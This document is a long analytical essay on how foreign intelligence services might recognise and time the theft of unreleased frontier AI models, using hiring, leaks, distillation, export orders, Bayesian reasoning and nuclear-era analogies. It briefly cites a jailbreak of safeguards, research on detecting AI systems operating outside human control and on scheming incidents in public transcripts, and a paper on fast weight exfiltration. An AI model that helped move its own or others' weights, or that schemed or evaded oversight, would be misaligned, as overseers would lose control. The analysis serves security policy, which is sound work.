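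| Anthropic | 5 for its coding product, several for training environments, none for its own chips | It is concentrating on its existing products |

The ads reveal the most when a company enters a new field, because an ad for a camera engineer stands out at a company that makes chatbots. They reveal less about models. Research made up only 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one listing may lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 open roles may already be large or may not exist yet.

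The ads for reinforcement learning jobs came closest to describing a future model. Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds very realistic, long tasks for training agents, which suggests it wanted models that could work alone for longer. But months pass before a lab finds a new employee and that person starts work and contributes, so an ad like this is better evidence of what a lab wants from later models than of what it already has.

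Denain and Hutcheson published their analysis two days before the Mythos leak, when Anthropic had probably finished the model and some partners may already have been trying it. The analysis correctly describes a company improving its core products, but contains no hint of a finished model in a new tier. This shows that a careful reading of the ads can miss such a model, but it isn't a fair test of what a determined analyst could find in them, because Denain and Hutcheson weren't looking for one.

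Chinese labs' ads have the same limits. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) could tell that ByteDance still relied on Nvidia chips to run its models and that DeepSeek was hiring for a data center in Inner Mongolia, but not how much computing power either company had. In one ad, the Chinese lab Z.ai does name a model, GLM-Image, and boasts that the team trained it entirely on Chinese chips. But Z.ai had already released that model, and a company can't attract applicants by boasting about one it is keeping secret.

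Companies can also write vaguer job ads. *Disclosing Labor Demand* (Sran, 2021) studied job postings by American manufacturers from 2014 to 2017, measuring how many words they used to describe jobs with similar requirements. A 2016 federal law gave companies better protection for trade secrets, provided they kept them secret. Afterwards, postings for innovative jobs became about three percentage points less specific relative to postings for other jobs, even though companies were asking for more specialised skills.

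The decline was smaller where suitable workers were hard to find, presumably because vague ads put off the people a company most wants. Fortune (2025) reports that leading AI researchers are extremely hard to find. If AI labs behave like Sran's manufacturers, their ads will remain fairly informative despite the value of their secrets.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether hiring reveals a particular AI model. The nearest research concerns companies' general prospects. *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, by Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues, finds that a rise in a company's job postings tends to precede better performance, especially when the company is hiring to grow rather than to replace people. A Philadelphia Fed article describes research in which ads for new kinds of work reveal a company's technological ambitions. Neither finding helps much with a lab already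 known to be growing and ambitious. To test hiring properly, researchers could show the ads that labs posted before a past release to analysts who don't know what was released, and ask them what was coming.

Departures are harder to interpret because people leave for many reasons. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, he complained that OpenAI cared more about "shiny products" than safety. This revealed a dispute inside the company but not the strength of its models. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. The recruiting company Zero G Talent thinks the move shows where Anthropic is heading. It might mean more work on biology, but Jumper hadn't disclosed his role. The day before Jumper's move, Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini models, had announced he was moving to OpenAI. An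 observer could take both departures as bad news about Google's next model or as evidence that rivals were offering better jobs.

People who leave a lab may know exactly which internal model is best, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly, sooner than what they know about methods. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months. At the pace Anthropic was replacing its internal models in late 2026, someone who had left a year earlier would be describing a model the lab had since replaced several times.

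### Why using a model is better evidence than hearing about it

When Mythos appeared, outsiders disagreed about how seriously to take it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion "fear-based marketing". Lindner couldn't tell how much of the danger was real. Altman had a commercial reason to be dismissive and Anthropic had one to impress, so further statements from either company would not have settled much.

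People who used the model could report their results. Mozilla said it had used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network by itself, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. These results made it difficult to dismiss the model's cyber abilities as marketing.

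Even so, 271 fixes don't measure how far ahead Mythos was. That depends on how many flaws Mozilla would have found by putting the same effort and money into an older model. Someone with access can test this by giving both models the same task, but someone who only reads about the fixes has to rely on Mozilla having made the comparison.

A user can also choose which tasks to test. A general score may not show the ability that a foreign service cares about, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's skill at attacking software. The service could test the model on that kind of work, see how often it fails and compare it with its own country's best models. It could also see how much the answers cost and how long they took, which would help it judge whether its own chips were sufficient.

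Another sign of a model's worth is how much its developer relies on it. In a risk report, Anthropic says that its staff use Mythos Preview heavily for coding, producing data and other work. A company has little reason to make its own engineers use a mediocre model, even if it praises that model to customers. But this is still only Anthropic's description, and an outsider can't see which tasks the engineers still do themselves.

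Testing a commercial model can also mislead an intelligence service. Many of the model's safeguards exist to block the uses that would interest the service most, so the model may seem less capable than it is. If the service stole the weights and trained away the safeguards, it might get a stronger tool than the one it had tested. Partners may have access to a version with fewer restrictions, but they can't tell whether the lab has a better one that it isn't serving them.

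### What organizations in China could query

In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI described how much access Chinese companies had to American models. Although American labs restrict access from China, the companies' distillation campaigns involved millions of exchanges, and the Chinese government was likely aware of them. Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. By mid-2026, Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

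The companies also seem to have known what each model was good for. The agencies say the companies tried to copy the best capabilities of every American frontier model. MiniMax tried to copy reasoning and software engineering from several Claude and Gemini models, while DeepSeek wanted legal and creative writing, among other things. The companies could hardly have made these choices without comparing the models first. If Chinese intelligence can obtain what they learned, it knows in detail the strengths of each American lab's public models.

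That picture would make a leak more informative. A claim of "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 means much more to someone who has spent months testing Opus 4.6. The picture could also help a service guess which lab had the best unreleased model for a particular purpose, provided the labs kept their relative strengths.

The advisory contains at least one error. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. This doesn't cast much doubt on the general finding, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies earlier in 2026.

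Distillation can also make a rival seem closer than it is. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House official Michael Kratsios's warning that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones. If such a model does well on familiar tests but worse on new problems, Chinese officials who trusted the tests might underestimate what they would gain from stealing an American model.

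The agencies want labs to give subtly altered answers to anyone they suspect of distillation, to make the copied data less useful. The same defense would interfere with a foreign service's evaluation, because a service that didn't realize it was getting worse answers would underestimate the model.

The campaigns are evidence of access only to deployed models, not to the internal models that would replace them. A model limited to partners is an intermediate case. Some people outside the lab can query it, but far fewer have legitimate access than to a public model, and the lab can watch their accounts more closely.

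### The American access order of June 2026

In a short-lived order on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. The News reports that Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

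In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressed a fear that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which might use them for cyberattacks. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports this, citing a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, but understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

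On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Under his letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needs a license even for "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 after 18 days of restrictions, and Lutnick wrote that the two sides had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

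The order naming Fable 5 would have told a foreign service little about which models mattered, because Fable 5 was already a commercial product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An analyst would also have given the order too much weight by treating it as an expert judgment of the model's strength. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, but outsiders could check that claim by trying the other models.

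The order came late as protection against recognition. It could stop foreign employees from using the models, but they would still remember what they had seen. Restricting access during development would be more effective, but it would also disrupt a lab with many foreign researchers more. In 2024 OpenAI could not legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality, and policy researchers warned that barring foreign talent could seriously slow American AI.

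A less publicized change that month may reveal more about unreleased models. On 2 June the White House set up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before their release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) doubts that the process is really voluntary, given the threat of export controls. Through these reviews, more government officials learn about a model early, and their responses can become public. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A foreign service that hears of such a request learns that officials are worried about a model most people can't yet try. But as with Fable 5, they may be worried about its safeguards rather than any unusual ability.

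## How reliable the whole assessment is

A foreign service would combine what it learned from compute, disclosures, leaks and users, but it could still raise a false alarm by taking an ordinary model for an exceptional one. It could also miss an exceptional model, either by taking it for an ordinary one or by not noticing it at all.

A false alarm wastes an operation and may lose the service its access to the lab, but the service will probably discover the mistake because its own country's researchers can test the copy. After a miss, the service goes without the advantage the model would have given it, and it may never learn of the mistake if the lab keeps the model for internal use. A service that learned only from past operations would therefore get better at avoiding false alarms without noticing its misses.

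How sure the service needs to be depends on the size of these costs. If stealing an exceptional model brings a gain G, and stealing an ordinary one brings a loss C, the theft is worthwhile on average when:

probability that the model is exceptional > C ÷ (C + G)

The service needs to be more than 50% sure if the loss is as large as the gain, and more than 25% sure if the gain is three times the loss. A service that expects only one chance has a larger loss, C, because if it chooses badly it also loses its chance at every later model. The formula leaves out operations that fail, and including them would raise the required confidence further.

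### How indicators combine

Suppose 10% of new internal models are exceptional, and some signal, such as excited talk among a lab's staff, appears for 80% of the exceptional models and 40% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.) Of 1,000 models, 100 are exceptional and 900 are not. The signal appears for 80 of the exceptional models and 360 of the others, so a model with the signal has about an 18% chance of being exceptional (80 out of 440).

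| Evidence about a model | Exceptional models that fit | Ordinary models that fit | Chance that the model is exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One signal | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Two independent signals | 64 | 144 | 31% |
| A second signal that repeats the first | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| A direct test that flags 90% of exceptional models and 5% of the rest | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Two signals are independent here if, among models of the same kind, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. Even with two independent signals, a service would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right. It would need more than four independent signals of this strength to learn as much as it would from one direct test, which usually means getting someone to use the model.

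Requiring more evidence also increases misses. A service that acts on one signal overlooks 20 of the 100 exceptional models, and one that waits for both overlooks 36. The direct test misses only 10, so it reduces both kinds of error.

The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the quality of the evidence. If only 2% of internal models were exceptional, a model that tested positive on the same direct test would have about a 27% chance of being exceptional. An outsider has no good way to find out the true share.

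### When several reports have one source

Signals that a model is important can depend on each other. Reporters often hear about a model from the lab, executives then answer questions about the story, and investors trade on both. In the invented example, an analyst who counted the press reports, executives' remarks and market reactions as separate evidence would raise their estimate from 10% to 47%, when the right answer might still be 18%.

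In the first days after the Mythos leak, nearly all public knowledge of the model came from Anthropic's draft, which a spokesperson partly confirmed and other writers repeated. The confirmation added some evidence, since Anthropic could have corrected the draft or declined to comment, but Anthropic was still describing its own product.

People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They rate capital investment as a robust sign that the industry believes in near-term progress, partly because investors risk their own money, but they add that markets can be irrational. That belief is also about the industry as a whole, not a particular model.

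Most sources are only partly independent. If the second signal in the example had a 50% chance of merely repeating the first and was otherwise independent, the two together would raise the chance to 22%, which is closer to the result from one signal than from two independent ones. An analyst usually can't measure the overlap, but can ask how each source could have known. For example, a partner who has used the model could know something that a columnist who has only read about it could not.

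### What stays inside the labs

Two studies from 2026 help show which evidence an outsider can't get, although neither is about choosing a model to steal. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether open-source intelligence (assessment from public material) could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts and sorted the traces such systems leave by how much access an observer needs. Anyone can see public code and incident databases, but some network data is visible only to network operators. The most informative traces, such as a model's internal logs, stay with AI companies.

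The most trusted open methods work best on models that people outside the lab use. For example, the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming. If only a lab's staff can use a model, there is no such collection of public transcripts to search.

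One expert said that monitoring traffic to the companies that run frontier models is the most reliable detection strategy available. This can show that someone is using a frontier model, but Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that such traffic is now so common that its volume alone means little. The traffic would also reveal little about which model was answering, and staff who use an internal model may not send traffic over the public internet.

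Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The best data belongs to the labs: internal productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of how research gets done. Sarma and colleagues think outsiders who tried to infer the degree of automation from indirect signs would get "far less reliable" results.

They rate trends in computing power as highly robust and predictions of specific dates as weak. But the ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, and they apply to forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Computing power can be a robust sign that the field is advancing but a poor guide to one lab's best model.

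Even insiders can misjudge what they see. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date. But an employee who tells a foreign service that a new model has doubled everyone's speed could still be sincerely mistaken, and several colleagues could share that impression.

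### The missing papers of 1942

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made perhaps the best-known inference of this kind. According to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one.

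Flyorov was right, and the silence was deliberate. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, describes how physicists tried in 1939 to reach a voluntary agreement to stop publishing further data. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused to join, and publication continued fairly freely for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published, mainly because of papers on uranium fission.

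But American journals could have stopped publishing nuclear research simply because most physicists were doing other war work. Flyorov would have known this explanation well, since Soviet nuclear research had stopped for the same reason in 1941. He had co-discovered a form of fission, so he was well placed to judge between the explanations. Even so, the missing papers could show only that a project probably existed, not how far it had got or what kind of bomb it would produce.

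His letter may not have changed much by itself. A second review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, says that the Soviet security chief Lavrentiy Beria first drew Stalin's attention to British and American plans for a bomb in early 1942. Beria was already directing espionage against the Allied work. Stalin authorized new nuclear research that September, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article, says that Flyorov returned from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

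This order of events fits what modern investigators told Bollinger and colleagues: they treat a missing digital footprint as a reason to look more closely, not as confirmation. The same inference would be harder to make about an AI lab. Flyorov could learn something from the missing papers because physicists had been publishing until recently. A lab that always keeps its best methods and unfinished models secret is equally silent about exceptional models and ordinary ones. Only a change would be informative, for example if a lab that had been publishing scores for its newest internal models suddenly stopped.

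### The bomb that came early

American analysts had more evidence about the Soviet bomb than Flyorov had about the American one, but did worse. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates from October 1946, when the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Steury notes that the agency's estimates had become more precise but less accurate.

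The analysts relied on uranium much as people rely on chips to estimate the size of AI models. Prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had little rich ore, and the analysts used them to estimate how much bomb material it could produce. They then based their timetable on the American project. But by 1946 Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that, though poorer than the American ones, were good enough for a bomb. The analysts also left out the help the Soviet project got from espionage, from German scientists and from knowing that a bomb could be built.

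Better evidence reached the CIA in early 1947. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied that Soviet plants could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. Shipping documents, laboratory samples and wartime aerial photographs supported the report.

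The analysts noticed that the estimated Soviet ore reserves could not support production on that scale. They decided that the program must be going badly rather than doubt the estimate. An analyst could make the same mistake today by dismissing a good report of a very strong model because the lab seemed to lack the compute to train it. Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 showed that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models needed.

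Other evidence may have made the late date seem safer. An American memorandum from July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, says that a lack of progress had seriously disturbed "the highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947. Even if that was true, the information was a year old. British intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951, which was closer but still too late. Both forecasts depended mainly on uranium, so the British one did little to check the American one.

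Steury gives several possible reasons for the failure. One of the agency's own scientists blamed hubris. Many of the analysts came from research and may have trusted geological data more than reports from covert sources. The office also gave the subject little attention, and none of its roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 dealt with it alone.

Direct measurement did much better. According to Burr, a historian of nuclear policy, the CIA's director told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific on 9 September 1949, 11 days after the Soviet test, and gave an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis. The United States did not yet have a fuller detection system that added seismic and acoustic methods, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Radioactive debris was enough, but it appeared only after the bomb had been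 tested. An outsider who tries an AI model on its release day likewise gets a reliable answer, but late.

The comparison exaggerates how wrong an AI estimate is likely to be. The CIA was trying to date a single event with no earlier examples, whereas labs release several models a year. A service could write down what it expected of each one, compare this with the released model and correct its methods. It couldn't do this for models that a lab never released.

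### DeepSeek before and after R1

Arnold cited senior American officials' surprise at DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as evidence that a rival's progress is hard to see. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that Anthropic had considered DeepSeek probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year. If so, people who followed the field closely could see the signs, and the officials had missed them.

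Amodei said this after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than a prediction dated before R1's release would be. His claim is also about a company, whereas a service choosing a model to steal would need to know that the model was coming and how good it would be. Anthropic could have known which Chinese lab to watch without knowing either of those things about R1.

After the release, many people made the opposite error and concluded that DeepSeek had done for about $6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei thought they were "way overreacting", because the cost of reaching a given level of quality had been falling about fourfold a year and DeepSeek fit that trend. At that rate, matching a model trained six months to a year earlier should cost a quarter to a half as much. On this view, R1 was a good model and a milestone for China, but not evidence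 of a secret method that made American spending pointless.

Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter chip export controls. But the later finding that the $5.6 million covered only one training run supports the claim that people had misread the cost.

People could learn how good R1 was by trying it, but not what it had taken to make. Amodei cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of several kinds, and noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. This uncertainty matters less to a thief than to someone who wants to know how soon the developer could build another model, because a stolen copy works equally well whatever it took to train.

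### A guess about Mythos

A guess recorded before the answer is known is a fairer test than an account given afterwards. *My picture of the present in AI* records what its author believed at the start of April 2026, after the Mythos leak and before Anthropic's announcement. The author expected Mythos to be significantly more capable than earlier models and much more expensive to run, and thought larger or better pretraining was a major reason. The author warned that some of the guesses would certainly be wrong.

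Later events support the first two guesses. Anthropic charged a high price for Mythos Preview, and partners used it to find thousands of serious software flaws. But the leaked draft had already described the model as powerful and expensive, so the author may have been repeating Anthropic. The author's own guess was that the gains would feel especially large in skills where reinforcement learning helps less. Mythos instead became best known for finding software flaws, a task that suits reinforcement learning because the results are relatively easy to check. The guess could still be right, since a model can improve most in areas that attract less attention.

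The author first guessed that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, then halved the figure to about 5 × 10²⁶ after working through an example. In the example, Anthropic used a third of the roughly 500,000 chips in an Amazon data center for three months at 30% of their peak speed. A commenter considered 10²⁷ reasonable after a similar calculation from the power available to AI companies. Both calculations estimate how much compute a lab could have used and assume that it used that much, so they are not independent evidence of a very large training run.

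Kaplan put most of the year's Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that both guesses may be too high, unless Mythos was an exception. An outsider still can't tell whether the author's revised estimate was about right or at least five times too high.

In April, the author also estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, but had sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. METR later estimated, using evidence from July onwards, that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. The April estimate may have been too low, or progress may have accelerated in between. The two figures also measure different things, since METR compared Anthropic's pace with an earlier trend, while the author estimated the effect of AI tools. But a foreign service still relying on the April figure in autumn would have been badly out of date.

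The author judged well whether an important model existed and what it would be like to use, with considerable help from a leak. The estimates of how Anthropic made the model and how much it sped up research are still uncertain or went out of date within months.

### What China's intelligence chief has said

Chinese officials have publicly recognized at least two American models as important. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen considered them signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find software flaws and develop malware. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

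The article proves that the ministry's leadership knew about the models and took their cyber abilities seriously. It doesn't show when the ministry first did so. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, and Western governments had been giving similar warnings since at least June, so Chen could have written the article entirely from public sources.

Chen's article also doesn't show that the ministry failed to recognize Mythos before the announcement. An intelligence chief would hardly reveal secret knowledge of an American lab in a public journal. The ministry could have published the same article whether it had known about Mythos since the winter or learned of it from the news, so the article provides almost no evidence about the recognition lag. The same is true of Chen's silence about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model for cyber work released less than two weeks earlier.

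Chen was also making a political argument, criticizing export controls and closed models and presenting China as the open alternative. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, had reported in August that Chinese officials were privately worried that someone could turn Mythos, which they couldn't get, into an offensive weapon. If that is right, the public warning reflected a real concern. This suggests that an unreleased model would stand out to China for its cyber ability, but it doesn't show that China could identify such a model before its announcement.

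### Deliberate deception

A lab that knew foreign services were watching could try to cause either error, by making an ordinary model look exceptional to waste an attacker's effort, or by making an exceptional one look ordinary. In both cases, the lab would try to make signals appear equally often for exceptional and ordinary models. In the invented example, if the lab arranged for excited talk to accompany 80% of its ordinary models too, hearing such talk would leave the chance that a model is exceptional at 10%.

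Companies have already done things, apparently for commercial reasons, that could mislead a spy. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, and released a substantially different version. They also report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for the test learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. An intelligence service that trusted either company's results would have risked a false alarm.

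Some of the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed therefore treat AI companies as interested parties, even when those companies publish safety results. One suspected that dramatic stories about AI, including those about systems going rogue, may serve to impress investors. The expert cited a social network that its owners promoted as a place for AI agents. Later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts.

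An analyst who had only the leaked Mythos draft could not have ruled out a publicity stunt, and partners' results settled the question only later. A company would risk more by making false statements in a prospectus than by publishing a flattering test score, because investors could sue. An analyst might therefore trust financial filings more than test scores, but filings contain much more information about spending than about the quality of any model.

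Governments might also deceive rivals, for example by asking labs to keep up a normal flow of announcements while hiding an important model. That would avoid the mistake that revealed the American bomb project to Flyorov, but it would require cooperation from competing companies and many employees. In 1939, physicists could not get even a small group to agree on silence. Pretending to have an important model is risky if rivals might respond as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, because a state that believed the bluff could sabotage the lab.

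It is also easy to suspect deception where there was none. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later suggested that a Soviet deception program had misled the West about uranium. Steury rejects this because the analysts' confidence came from the prewar surveys. They had drawn the wrong conclusion from honest data, so looking harder for Soviet tricks would not have corrected their mistake.

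A lab can hide a model's strength more easily than it can fake it. Anthropic could have kept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to itself, for example, but nobody could have faked it. A careful service that acts only on demonstrated results is therefore more likely to miss a strong model than to mistake a weak one for strong. A lab that hid such results would lose attention from customers and investors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to publicize theirs.

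## How much time recognition gives the attacker

A service that has correctly judged a model to be important still has to reach the file and copy it, and the lab goes on training better models in the meantime. The attacker's delay starts on the day the model first works inside the lab:

delay = recognition lag + time to reach the weights + time to copy them

Whether the delay is short enough depends on when the developer releases the model and when it builds a better one. Before the release, a thief with a copy can use a model the public can't, and until the successor exists, that model is the lab's best. Either event can come first. Anthropic's internal model from September 2026 had a stronger successor by November, and the company had released neither.

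The steps can also overlap. A service may spend years getting into a lab before the lab starts training the model it eventually takes, as Chinese intelligence does in *AI 2027*. Once the service knows which weights it wants, it needs almost no further time to reach them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shortened the estimated time to transfer the weights from months to days. For most services, recognizing the model and getting access to it would therefore take longer than copying it.

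### What the dates show

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Microsoft added the model to Bing in February without naming it, so some people used GPT-4 for weeks before they knew what it was. An intelligence service that needed four months after training to recognize and copy the model would still have had it about three months before the release.

The dates for Mythos Preview are less exact. Many partners had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, so it must have existed by about mid-March, before the leak that revealed it to the public.

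Two lists cover Anthropic's unreleased models from later that year. METR's assessment lists them by when training finished, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Kaplan's chart gives a month for each model. Some models may be on both lists under different labels. The capability scores don't show which, because the two sources score the same model differently. The released model Opus 5.5, for example, has 174.5 points in METR's report and 177.4 on Kaplan's chart. The six rows for Anthropic's internal models in the table below may therefore describe as few as three models.

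OpenAI's chart plots models by "release or evaluation date", according to Raschka's caption, so OpenAI may have finished its unreleased model well before November. Rumors could also have reached some people before the first public signs listed here.

| Model | Finished or in use inside the lab | First public sign | Interval between them | Partner access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
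| GPT-4 | August 2022 | By February 2023 | Up to six months | By February 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Mythos Preview | By about mid-March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | At least a week or two | By about mid-March 2026 | Partners only |
| Anthropic, Model 2 | July 2026 | August 2026 | Up to two months | Unknown | Not by 5 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Model 3 | August–September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | One to three months | Unknown | Not by 5 November 2026 |
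| Anthropic, Model 4 | September–October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Up to two months | Unknown | Not by 5 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, August model on Kaplan's chart | August 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Up to four months | Unknown | Not by 4 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, September model on Kaplan's chart | September 2026 | By 4 December 2026 | Up to three months | Unknown | Not by 4 December 2026 |
| Anthropic, November model on Kaplan's chart | November 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Up to five weeks | Unknown | Not by 4 December 2026 |
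| OpenAI, unreleased model | By 22 November 2026 | 22 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not by 4 December 2026 |

A service that relied on public signs would usually have been too late to get Anthropic's best model. Anyone who first heard of the August model from Kaplan's chart learned at the same time that Anthropic had two better ones. METR's list also supports this, since Anthropic finished a new model every month or two and the public heard about Model 3 only after Model 4 existed.

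The November model is an exception. If the chart shows when Anthropic finished it, the model was less than five weeks old when Kaplan disclosed it, and it was still the strongest the company was using. A service that already had access to the weights could have acted in time, but one that still had to find a way in would have needed the model to stay the newest for several more months.

Releases have followed one another almost as quickly. According to 机器之心, Mythos Preview appeared in April, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, so Anthropic may have built both on the same pretrained model. If so, a thief who stole Mythos Preview in April had about two months before a closely related model went on sale.

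### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab finishes a better model every two months. A foreign service takes one month to recognize that a new model matters and three more to reach the weights and copy them. By the end of those four months, the stolen model is two generations old.

Suppose the service already had access to the lab's systems and could copy the model in three weeks. Including the month spent recognizing the model, the delay would be about 1.7 months, and the stolen model would still be the newest. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

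| Assumption changed | Delay in months | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Recognition is immediate | 3 | 1 |
| Recognition takes two months | 5 | 2 |
| Access is in place and copying takes three weeks | 1.7 | 0 |
| Access is in place, but recognition takes two months | 2.7 | 1 |
| The lab finishes a better model every month | 4 | 4 |
| The lab finishes a better model every six months | 4 | 0 |

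Access matters most among the things a service can control. Even perfect recognition doesn't help enough if the rest of the operation takes three months, because the lab will have replaced the model by then. How quickly the lab produces new models matters just as much, but the service can't control that.

Once a service has access, though, recognition becomes the longest part of its delay. In the example, it takes one of the 1.7 months, and if it took two months, the service would miss the newest model. Keeping a model quiet for a few extra weeks could therefore significantly hinder a well-prepared attacker, unless the attacker also has a lab employee who can report on the model.

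The example is too pessimistic about slow services because it assumes that a service picks a model at the start and sticks with it. Much of the work of getting into a lab would be the same whichever model the service wanted, so it could wait to choose until it reached the weights. By then it would have recognized the first successor, which the lab finished in the second month. It would take that model and end up one generation behind.

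Lasting access also gives a service several chances to recognize a model worth stealing. The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach, which began in 2019, had an estimated 14 months of undetected access, long enough for the lab in this example to finish seven models. A service that overlooked the first few could still steal a later one.

### Faster progress

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests that thieves have less and less time. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

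The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR estimated that growth in Anthropic's capability index alone was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

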